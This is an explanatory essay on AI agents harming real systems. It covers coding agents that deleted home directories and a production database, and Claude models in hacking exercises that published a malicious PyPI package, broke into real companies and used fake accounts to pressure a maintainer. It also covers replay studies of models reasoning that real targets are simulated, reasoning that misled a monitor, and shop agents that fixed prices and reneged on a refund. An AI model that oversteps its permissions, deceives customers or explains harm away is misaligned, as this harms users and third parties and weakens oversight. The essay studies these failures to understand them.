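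Another developer, Bruno Lemos, had asked only for a small set of test data to try out an app on his own computer. *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026) reports that the model did this properly and ran its tests, but then began a cleanup he had not requested and wiped his live service's production database. Lemos would have lost far more if he had not made a backup by hand an hour earlier.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, gave OpenAI's explanation on 16 July (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly occurred when users had turned on full access and were running Codex without a sandbox or auto-review, a feature in which a second model checks risky commands. The model tried to redefine $HOME to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

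Such a mistake is easy to make because a new value for a variable often applies only to one command or one session. If the agent sets $HOME to a scratch folder in one session and later runs a command to delete $HOME in another, the command targets the user's own folder, even though it looks the same as it would have in the first session.

The explanation fits Shumer's case well but Lemos's badly, because Lemos's involved a production database rather than a home directory. Codex's default sandbox limits edits to the current project and blocks network access, so it would have protected Shumer's other files, and also Lemos's database if that was on another machine. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) quotes Sottiaux as promising better permissions, updates to the standing instructions that Codex gives the model, and safeguards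 in the surrounding software, and as saying that such deletions happened "extremely rarely". OpenAI was therefore changing the model's instructions within about a week of its release, although it had trained the model to need no extra prompting to be cautious.

Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, an unsigned and undated news digest, reports that OpenAI also instructed Codex not to reuse system variables such as $HOME, strengthened the automatic checks on dangerous deletion commands, and added reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour. If the last point is right, the company again responded to a real loss by penalising it in training. The new training cannot have protected users at first, because Codex was still running the July versions of the models on 6 August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026).

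### A narrow habit or ordinary mistakes?

The simulated user may have taught the models only to leave a user's fresh edits alone, because they were rewarded for that, and not to protect other people's data in general. The case of the virtual machines supports this interpretation, because Sol deliberately chose other machines when it could not find the ones it had permission to delete. The case of Lemos's database also supports it, though less clearly, because the model may have thought it was a test database.

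The other possibility is that these were ordinary mistakes, which became destructive because users had removed the barriers. Programmers also confuse variables and delete the wrong folder. The problem is not confined to GPT-5.6 or to OpenAI. In March 2026, a user reported in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026) that GPT-5.4, also with full access, had deleted files from the desktop and several project folders. An Anthropic model erased a developer's home directory after a mix-up of variables, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. Anthropic's models did not go through OpenAI's training with a simulated user, so a flaw specific to that training cannot explain the Anthropic case.

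Ordinary error is the better explanation for the home directories, but training may still have contributed. An agent can print the value of $HOME with one short command before deleting anything, and the cleanup arithmetic easily justifies that check. In a disposable container, however, the home directory often holds little that the task needs, so an agent that skips the check usually loses no reward, and training doesn't correct the mistake.

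Human supervision is a weak substitute because deletion can be very fast. OpenAI advises users to supervise Codex, particularly on long tasks. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Anthropic's coding agent deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At that rate, a user who took ten seconds to notice and react would lose more than 4,600 files.

The OpenAI card for Astra describes a controlled test of OpenAI's models in simulated workplace applications such as email, web browsing and project management. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous and put similar items side by side to make mistakes easy, but every task had a safe solution. It ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model must stop and get the user's approval.

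| Model | Destructive actions, no policy | Destructive actions, with policy | All unwanted outcomes, no policy | All unwanted outcomes, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

With the policy, Sol committed no destructive actions in this test, even without retraining. It could apparently recognise a destructive step and stop, but did not always do so unless told. This suggests that its training had not made caution a general default. Astra achieved the same result without the policy, after training that included many examples of what OpenAI calls common sense in agentic environments, so broader training may be able to replace the policy. However, Astra differs from Sol in many other ways, so the result cannot be attributed entirely to its training.

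The test is less informative about the July deletions. An agent that believes it is deleting its own scratch folder has no reason to ask for approval, unless the policy requires approval for every deletion. The tasks were also in office applications and a browser, where a mixed-up variable is unlikely to matter. In the simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol's. When OpenAI excluded every case where either model mentioned this, Astra still received about 57% fewer level-3 flags. The next section covers whether agents behave differently when they believe the harm is real.

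### What would settle it

The most useful experiment would be to train two copies of the same model, one with the simulated user and one without, and then test both on tasks where they could destroy things that were not at risk in training, such as databases, virtual machines and home directories. If the copy trained with the simulated user only preserved more recent edits, it would have learned a narrow habit, but if it also destroyed fewer databases, it would have learned something more general. OpenAI could run this experiment, but outsiders could not without access to the model and its training.

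Usage records could show how much of the damage is due to permissions. A few deletions mean little without the number of sessions in which they could have happened. If GPT-5.5 and the newer Sol delete the wrong folder equally often per thousand cleanups under full access, then Sol is no more error-prone, and the July reports may reflect how many people were trying it with full access. A higher rate for Sol on the same kinds of work would count against that explanation. The useful figure is the number of wrong deletion commands, including those that a sandbox blocked, since those are the same error without the data loss.

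Reading the models' written reasoning could help distinguish mistakes from overreach in individual cases. An agent that writes "remove my temporary folder" just before it deletes a home directory has mistaken the target. If an agent notes that the machines have different names and carries on, it has understood the target but misjudged what it was allowed to do. OpenAI found that Sol describes planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5 does, which made destructive behaviour easier to detect, so this method should be practical for Sol.

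The reported retraining could provide another test if OpenAI published rates for several kinds of loss from before and after it. Individual complaints can't replace those rates. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the GitHub user lasertiger blames the later GPT-6 Sol for more than $10,000 of damage after a request to restart a server. Even if the account is accurate, it doesn't show whether such damage has become rarer. If retraining reduced only the deletion of home directories, and databases and servers remained as exposed as before, OpenAI would have to identify each kind of loss and penalise it in training separately, usually after a user had already suffered it.

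## Does an agent act differently when it has evidence that the harm is real?

An agent that has practised mostly in sandboxes may harm a real system because it mistakes the system for another sandbox, and would have held back if it had known the system was real. Or it may act the same way even when it has evidence that the system is real. Clearer labels would help in the first case but would do little in the second, where the developer would have to change the training instead.

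Mistakenly believing that it is in a sandbox also excuses an agent less than it might seem. Suppose the coding agent with the full disk thinks there is a 5% chance that it is on a live machine, where the cleanup would destroy $3,000 worth of data. Skipping the check would then cost $150 on average, while the check still costs $5. The break-even point is the same 0.17% as before, so the agent would need to be more than 99.8% sure that it was in a sandbox to justify skipping the check.

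In the summer of 2026, AI models being tested on their hacking skills took harmful actions against real systems. Researchers then replayed the records of those runs but changed the evidence about whether the harm was real, to see if the models would act differently.

### Exercises that reached the real internet

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, each involving a different version of the company's AI model, Claude. In each, the model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves retrieving a hidden piece of data from a practice target. The model was given a fictional scenario and told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. The instructions did not list which systems were in scope. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic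 adds to its released products.

In the most serious incident, which spanned almost 1,900 actions, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and got into a security company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside machines had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to inspect them. That was luck, because anyone could have installed the package.

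In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. The models had repeatedly called the internet simulated in their written reasoning. In September, the company withdrew this explanation because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The same caution applies to using an agent's reasoning to explain why it deleted a file.

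To test the explanation, the researchers cut the record of a run at a chosen action, changed something in it, and had the model continue from there many times. In the longer replays, another Claude model simulated the computer's responses, so the actions had no real consequences. A grading model then classified what happened. People could check only some of the grades, so the absolute rates are uncertain. But a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect altered and unaltered replays about equally, so Anthropic places most confidence in comparisons between the two.

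### Evidence that changed the words but not the actions

Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that a system was real when shown it in isolation. The researchers showed each output that the computer had returned during the incident separately to a fresh copy of the model, and the copies classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the run, however, Mythos 5 clearly described the evidence as real in three cases, about 1% of its actions. It treated the output as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and did not mention whether the output was real in 27%.

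This gap alone doesn't prove biased reasoning. The model in the incident had read that it had no internet access and had some reason to believe it, so it could reasonably have assumed that what it saw was simulated. The fresh copies saw none of the preceding record.

But the model's answers changed during the run even though its instructions stayed the same. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400, even though evidence that the systems were real had accumulated in the meantime. Some of the change is related to memory. When the record of a long run grows too large, the model replaces it with a summary,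 and after the second summary the figure rose back to about 40%.

In the central experiment, the researchers altered the evidence just before the model committed to publishing the package, at action 67. In some replays they made the preceding output look more like the real internet, for example by adding details of genuine security certificates, and in others they made it look more fake. With the signs of reality added, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. At action 58, when the model was still looking over the systems it could reach, it acted outside its sandbox in between 74% and 89% of replays, whatever the evidence.

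At the end of these replays, the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real people or systems. Across both decision points, it acknowledged this in 17% of cases with the signs of reality and 10% without, with wide margins of error. So the evidence led the model to write that the target might be real, but seldom to acknowledge that anyone might be hurt. These results therefore don't show that it knew the harm was real and went ahead regardless. If its estimate of the harm barely changed, it isn't surprising that its actions barely changed too, although the evidence should have changed the estimate.

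Even the model's low estimates were too high to justify carrying on. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2% at most and said its immediate step was harmless in itself. But 1% is still six times the break-even point in the cleanup example. The researchers asked the model the same question whenever it admitted that harm was possible. In 56% of those cases it then said it was certain that everything was simulated, and it stopped or scaled down what it was doing in only 7%.

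When the researchers added one line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route. In 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. The model therefore seems to have some disposition to avoid real harm, but this had no visible effect on its actions until there was almost no doubt that the harm would be real. Deployers can't rely on that disposition, because real machines seldom carry such a label.

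A reminder of the rule to interact only with systems explicitly named in the task also worked, though not for long. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 55% after one turn of its own work, 45% after two turns, and 40% after three.

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. The replays may exaggerate it. The turns in between presumably came from the original run, so the edited record showed the model reading a rule and then ignoring it, and language models tend to continue in the manner of the text before them. Still, the result is a good reason to put a warning right before a dangerous step, such as in the output of a deletion tool, as well as at the start of a task that runs for hundreds of steps.

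It is harder to establish whether Mythos 5 internally represented the environment as real when its written reasoning referred to a simulation. Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions where the written reasoning referred to a simulation, the tool produced descriptions of a real environment. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

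The model's written belief matters even if it did not drive the actions, because it can mislead whoever is monitoring the model. One of Anthropic's automated monitors, which reads records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### An agent that knew the company was real

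Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user records and deleted an account at a real company, even though its reasoning described the website and its users as real. It had come across the company during an exercise involving a fictional company with almost the same name. Three other runs of the exercise targeted the same real company. When the researchers asked, the model answered that the company was real 89% of the time and claimed to have authorisation 75% of the time.

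The researchers then added either more evidence that the company was real or evidence that the model had no permission.

| Added to the record | Left the company alone | Only read data | More intrusive actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 48% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 77% | 21% | 2% |
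| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The registration record made almost no difference, as expected, since the model already accepted the point. The notice prevented most of the intrusive actions, and the operator's note prevented all of them. Unprompted, Opus 4.7 questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of replays, but when the researchers asked who had authorised its actions, it acknowledged every time that they were not permitted.

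A coding agent cleaning up a shared disk usually has no doubt that the files are real, but it may not know whose they are or whether it is allowed to delete them. Training in realistic environments would not teach it to ask first unless the reward also depended on respecting other people's property.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made a similar mistake in the fourth incident, which Anthropic has examined less closely. The model never described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, but in 87% of that reasoning it treated the outside machines as part of the exercise. It had tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software stopped the command from working.

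### The model that stopped

In the remaining incident, evidence of real harm does seem to have ended an attack. An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, lost contact with its practice target when the target shut down on schedule. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that this internet was a complete replica. It then attacked neighbouring systems and got into one. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

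Replays suggest this was a fortunate outcome. Starting from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each set of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If it tended to repeat its earlier decisions, it might carry on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

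Evidence did affect the model's behaviour, however. Replacing the real company's name with a fictitious one reduced the rate from 5.5% to zero. Opening the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real raised it to 100%, against 14% for a neutral opening. So this model acted on the conclusion that a target was real, but it seldom reached that conclusion from the evidence alone. When the researchers replayed its long deliberation, it concluded that the situation was simulated 75% of the time. A fresh copy of the model judged 66% of the same observations to be signs that the situation was real, compared with 31% in the original run.

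Pressure to finish the task is a plausible reason. When the researchers showed the model only unambiguous evidence that the situation was real, it never attacked the real targets, but it always went looking for simulated ones. They also changed the instructions so that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. With this option, it always quit within four turns of finding that its target had gone. When it started from a point where it was already debating what was real, it quit within ten turns 40% of the time.

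That remedy is easy to apply, and it fits how reinforcement learning works. If an agent earns no reward for giving up, a belief that permits another attempt can still lead to reward, whether or not the belief is true. Removing the penalty for stopping weakens that incentive, although the model in these replays was responding to an instruction and had not been retrained.

### Telling the model that its target is a person

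The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in July 2026. It had deliberately given the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the maintainer rejected the code and that the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed. In August, AISI's researchers were still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

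In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's team, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), tested this by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the code. They edited the summary that the model uses to resume a long task. They first removed words such as "persona" and "sim", which misdescribed real people and systems, and then added as many as 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real human unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was real. Separately, they asked the model what it thought of the situation.

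With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 replays that included all 16 clarifications, where preparing a further attack counted as continuing. Adding a section that explicitly told the model not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 replays.

This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which one plain statement kept Mythos 5 from uploading its package. Two differences might explain the conflict. Anthropic's statement was in the output the model had just received, while AISI's clarifications were in a summary of older work, and the reminder experiment suggests that recent text has much more influence. Anthropic's replay also began before the model had committed to the plan, while AISI's began when the malicious code was ready to submit. Neither team varied recency and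 commitment separately, so their results don't show which one matters.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm real people. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

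The team favours the explanation that the models reason towards whatever conclusion lets them continue the task. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant showed that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12% of answers it cited the date, 2026, as a sign of fakery, although 2026 was the actual year. All the clearly invalid arguments that the team found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random errors would have supported both conclusions.

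A simpler failure probably contributes, which is that models often seem not to consider real harm at all. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A direct question makes a model consider harm that it may overlook during a task. For example, an agent that can explain why nobody should delete a live database may still not check whether the one it is working on is live. A good answer in an interview is therefore weak evidence of careful work.

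### Newer models, and what simulated tests can show

Both organisations also built new simulated exercises to compare models from the start of a run. Anthropic's could not be solved within the stated scope, and Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. AISI used 100 scenarios and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

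| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 has the worst results in both tests. The absolute rates depend heavily on each test's design, since Anthropic counted a wider range of actions and its automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. Neither set of figures is an estimate of how often a deployer would see such an attack.

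The problem also appeared outside hacking exercises. Anthropic gave models coding and data tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

These tests can't fully show whether a model would harm something it believed to be real. In Anthropic's hacking scenario, every run with a severely harmful action also contained a statement that at least part of the environment was fake, and the environment was fake. Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described the people as bots or actors. The newer models concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and when they did, they were less likely to do serious harm.

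A model may also behave better than usual because it suspects someone is testing its conduct. Mythos 5 wrote about this possibility in only 2% of AISI's runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better detection of tests. They had the opposite problem with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which attempted delivery in 32% of runs but wrote in 89% that the results of its commands were fabricated. Its actions still broke the rules of the exercise, but they are weak evidence of how it would treat a real maintainer.

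These beliefs can also arise in real deployments. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI measurement that found a 0.76% rate of such reasoning in the company's real internal traffic. If that is a share of tasks, a company running 1,000 tasks a day could expect seven or eight in which the agent questions whether its work is real.

### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the end of August the company had identified two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company's September assessment calls these faults biased reasoning and recklessness, and traces biased reasoning back through the training records.

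Sandboxed training may encourage models to assume that harm is not real. A model that decides "this is only a simulation" during training is usually right, and Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards that conclusion whenever they are unsure. In one training task, Mythos 5 noted that using a colleague's credit card without clear authorisation might be misuse, then used it anyway, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. No colleague lost any money, so unless the reward penalised the payment, the episode gave the model no reason to treat a real card differently.

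The researchers found reckless, dishonest or destructive acts excused in this way in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes. These were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which had faults that made the intended solution unavailable. Within the affected task families, the rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late. Milder biased reasoning, such as arguing that a broken rule doesn't matter because the tests won't check it, fell from 3.4% of all episodes to 2.0%. It stayed roughly flat in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

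These rates fell, but they should have risen if reinforcement learning had rewarded such reasoning on balance. The fall doesn't entirely rule out the training as a cause, because a small number of rewarded episodes might still sustain the habit, and the classifiers could count only the reasoning that a model wrote down. It is also unclear how closely the mild cases relate to the severe reasoning in the incident. The company found no single root cause.

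The evidence about what reduces the problem is better. In some of Anthropic's training environments, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model is rewarded only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle. Researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with a wider set of environments that teach appropriate limits. Biased reasoning was then graded from 1 (best) to 10 in 12 scenarios. The midway copy averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the copy with the added environments about 2.8. Both later versions started from the same midway copy, so the comparison is fairer than one between separately trained models, although the grader was again a model and the scenarios were simulated.

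Anthropic had an early set of these environments when it trained Mythos 5 but left them out of the version it released. It had weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. It now regards leaving them out as a mistake. The released version also differed in that its reward penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Such a penalty makes asking first worthwhile for the agent only at a higher level of risk. Comparing the two original versions therefore can't separate the effect of that penalty from the effect of the missing environments.

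## Do language model agents weigh money and mistakes at the prices they are given?

A deployer who knows the cost of a lost file or a wrong answer could state it in the agent's instructions. The same model could then serve deployers with cheap data and deployers with expensive data without retraining. For this to work, the agent must estimate how likely a loss is and accept less risk when the stated cost is higher. Researchers have tested both abilities, mostly on quiz questions, where they can set the cost of a wrong answer exactly.

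### The price of a wrong answer

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed adding a scoring rule to each question. The rule contains a confidence target, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer is right with probability c, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t).

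The expected score from answering is positive only if the model's confidence, c, is greater than the target, t, so the model should otherwise abstain. A target of 0.5 corresponds to a loss of 1 point for a wrong answer, 0.75 to a loss of 3, and 0.9 to a loss of 9. Ordinary grading takes nothing off for a wrong answer, which sets t at zero and makes every guess worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for admitting ignorance.

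The cleanup decision has the same form. Compared with checking, skipping the check gains $5 if the directory holds nothing valuable and loses $2,995 if it does. This is equivalent to losing 599 points for every point gained, which gives a confidence target of 99.83%. The quiz experiments use much milder penalties.

The published version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more often as the stated target rose. Stating the rule also improved their scores. With a loss of 1 point per error, GPT-5 averaged 0.18 when the rule was stated and 0.05 when it was not. But with losses of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by refusing every question.

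Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found an even weaker response to penalties in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. They set penalties of 0.1 to 100 points for wrong answers and asked ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, to state their confidence with each answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident. Yet the models hardly changed how often they abstained, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that most of them usually got wrong. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

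Poor calibration explains part of this. GPT-4.1 mini stated an average confidence of about 91% on questions it nearly always got wrong, and at 91% confidence a model should answer even when the penalty for a mistake is 10. But the models' decisions also often didn't fit the confidence they stated. At penalties of 10 or more, only about a quarter of GPT-5 mini's decisions followed the rule for the confidence it had just given.

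The two experiments differ in the models, the questions and the wording. Kalai and colleagues told the models the threshold itself, whereas Wang and colleagues stated only the penalty and left the models to work out the threshold. Moon (2026) showed in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that wording can matter a great deal. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models and added a line to the prompt telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". At a target of 0.75, this line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the penalty for an error nine times as large, yet abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, it fell by 5.5 points.

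A model that already abstains on over 90% of questions can't abstain much more. But four other models in the experiment abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the same line, and the higher target raised their abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points. So if a deployer adds a stern warning about expensive mistakes and the agent becomes more careful, the wording may be the cause, and the agent might be just as careful if the stated cost were a tenth as large.

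Moon also told the model how likely its answer was to be correct, so that it didn't have to judge this itself. At a stated probability of 80%, for example, a model that applies the rule should answer if the target is 0.5 and abstain if it is 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the target, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.46. But when it had to judge its own answers, raising the target still changed its abstention rate by only 3.4 points. Moon didn't test the largest models.

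Confidence still seems to play a part in whether models answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) modelled the decision to abstain as a function of the model's confidence and the question's difficulty, to separate their effects. According to Moon, the study found that confidence predicts abstention and, in one model, causes it. Larger models also abstained more when instructed to use a higher threshold, but the thresholds they applied were far from the stated ones. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when told to answer if it was at least 10% confident. Each question had four options, so a blind guess would be right 25% of the time and GPT-4o should never have abstained.

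Models also have very different default cut-offs for abstaining. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test about Arctic science, GPT-5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions that had a correct option, the Claude models on 36% to 49%, and a model listed as ChatGPT Astra on 63%. Replacing the correct option with a wrong one raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average. A deployer who switches models may therefore change how heavily the agent weighs mistakes, even if the instructions stay the same.

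One way round the problem is to have the model report its confidence and let an ordinary program decide whether to answer by comparing that confidence with the threshold. Wang and colleagues calculated how this would have changed their ten models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam at high penalties. Every score improved, with GPT-5 mini's rising from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But every score stayed below zero, the score for always abstaining, because the models' reported confidence was too high, even though the program applied the penalty correctly.

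Correcting the models' confidence first can help if the correction suits the deployer's questions. When Moon corrected the models' probabilities using answers from the same test, a program applying the threshold clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a target of 0.5. But when the correction came from general trivia and the questions concerned less familiar facts, the program did worse than a policy of never answering at a target of 0.75. A suitable correction for a coding agent would require measuring how often cleanups go wrong on the deployer's own machines.

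### Fees, delays and the cost of finding out

An agent may also have to pay for a search, and a check takes time whether or not it finds anything. Liu and colleagues argue that agents tend to overfit to accuracy and ignore these fees and delays. They propose giving agents several tools that do the same job at different prices and speeds, sometimes with misleading names or hidden fees, to see whether they pick the cheapest adequate one.

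CostBench, published in November 2025, is a test of roughly this kind. The agent plans a trip using tools with stated prices and must find the cheapest sequence of tools that meets the request. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5 found the cheapest plan less than 75% of the time. Performance fell by around 40% when prices changed or tools failed partway through. Finding the cheapest plan requires search and arithmetic as well as attention to prices, so a model can fail this test even if it is trying to save money.

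Agents can also mishandle a fixed budget. *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, also from November 2025, reports that allowing search agents more tool calls did not keep improving their results, because they did not plan around the allowance. Adding a running display of how much they had used and how much remained helped. The agents had known their budget from the start but lacked an up-to-date figure when making each decision.

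Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, studied agents that know costs exist but not how much weight to give them. The agents collect three keys on a grid and leave through a door. Each agent sees only the squares around it and can spend energy to scan a wider area or reveal hidden squares. Hazards reduce its score and can spread. The agent is told that actions have costs and sees its running score, but it is not told to maximise the score or finish quickly.

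| Grid | Model | Games won | Average score in wins | Average steps in wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | GPT-5 mini | 34% | 6.4 | 23.2 |
| 6 × 6 | GPT-5.2 | 48% | 5.5 | 35.1 |
| 8 × 8 | GPT-5 mini | 22% | −0.5 | 31.9 |
| 8 × 8 | GPT-5.2 | 40% | −4.4 | 51.1 |
| 10 × 10 | GPT-5 mini | 30% | −2.2 | 41.7 |
| 10 × 10 | GPT-5.2 | 26% | −28.3 | 85.2 |

GPT-5.2 won more often on the two smaller grids, but GPT-5 mini won with fewer steps and a better score on all three grids. GPT-5 mini also scanned and measured more at the start, which probably helped it avoid later detours and hazards. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that some models partly infer the unstated goals.

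The scores support this only weakly, because they cover only wins. If GPT-5.2 won some difficult games that GPT-5 mini lost, those games would lower GPT-5.2's average without affecting GPT-5 mini's. On the largest grid, the comparison also uses only 13 wins for one model and 15 for the other. Still, a table of success rates would have hidden a large difference in how much the two models spend to win. A deployer who pays for each step would want to see both the success rates and the costs.

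Models seem to vary widely in how long they keep looking before they commit to an answer. In *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, Louapre (2026) had 12 models work out the secret rule of a card game by trying cards and deciding when to guess, and placed them on a scale from overcautious to reckless. This tendency is a default that comes with the model a deployer chooses, as are the differences in abstention on Arctic questions.

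### Running a shop

A simulated business can measure both costs and mistakes in money. In February 2025 Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders stock by email and sets prices, and its score is its final net worth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,218 over five runs, against $844 for a person who played once, but its worst run ended below the starting balance, at $476. Runs often collapsed after the agent misread a delivery date or forgot an order, and then pursued an irrelevant problem instead of returning to sales.

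That spring, Anthropic and Andon Labs ran a test with a real shop, called Project Vend. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with instructions to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Its net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. The largest drop came after it bought a batch of metal cubes, which staff had asked for as a joke, and sold them for less than it had paid. Customers also talked it into giving discounts. When somebody offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

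The model could subtract a purchase price from a sale price, but it often quoted a price without looking up what the item had cost, or gave way when a customer asked for a favour. Anthropic suspected that training it as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree. If so, the model followed a habit from training instead of the financial goal it had plainly been given.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran the shop, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The agent had better records of customers and stock, could see what each item had cost, and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose financial discipline, but it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. The required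 research seems to have helped more than the executive, but their effects are hard to separate because the models, tools and procedures all changed.

The opposite fault appeared in a later version of the simulation, where agents had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average over a simulated year. It also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay, and in a version with several competing agents it arranged to fix prices. The agent weighed money well, but cheating a customer did not lower its score. A deployer would face complaints, lawsuits or lost custom, so the objective again leaves out a cost.

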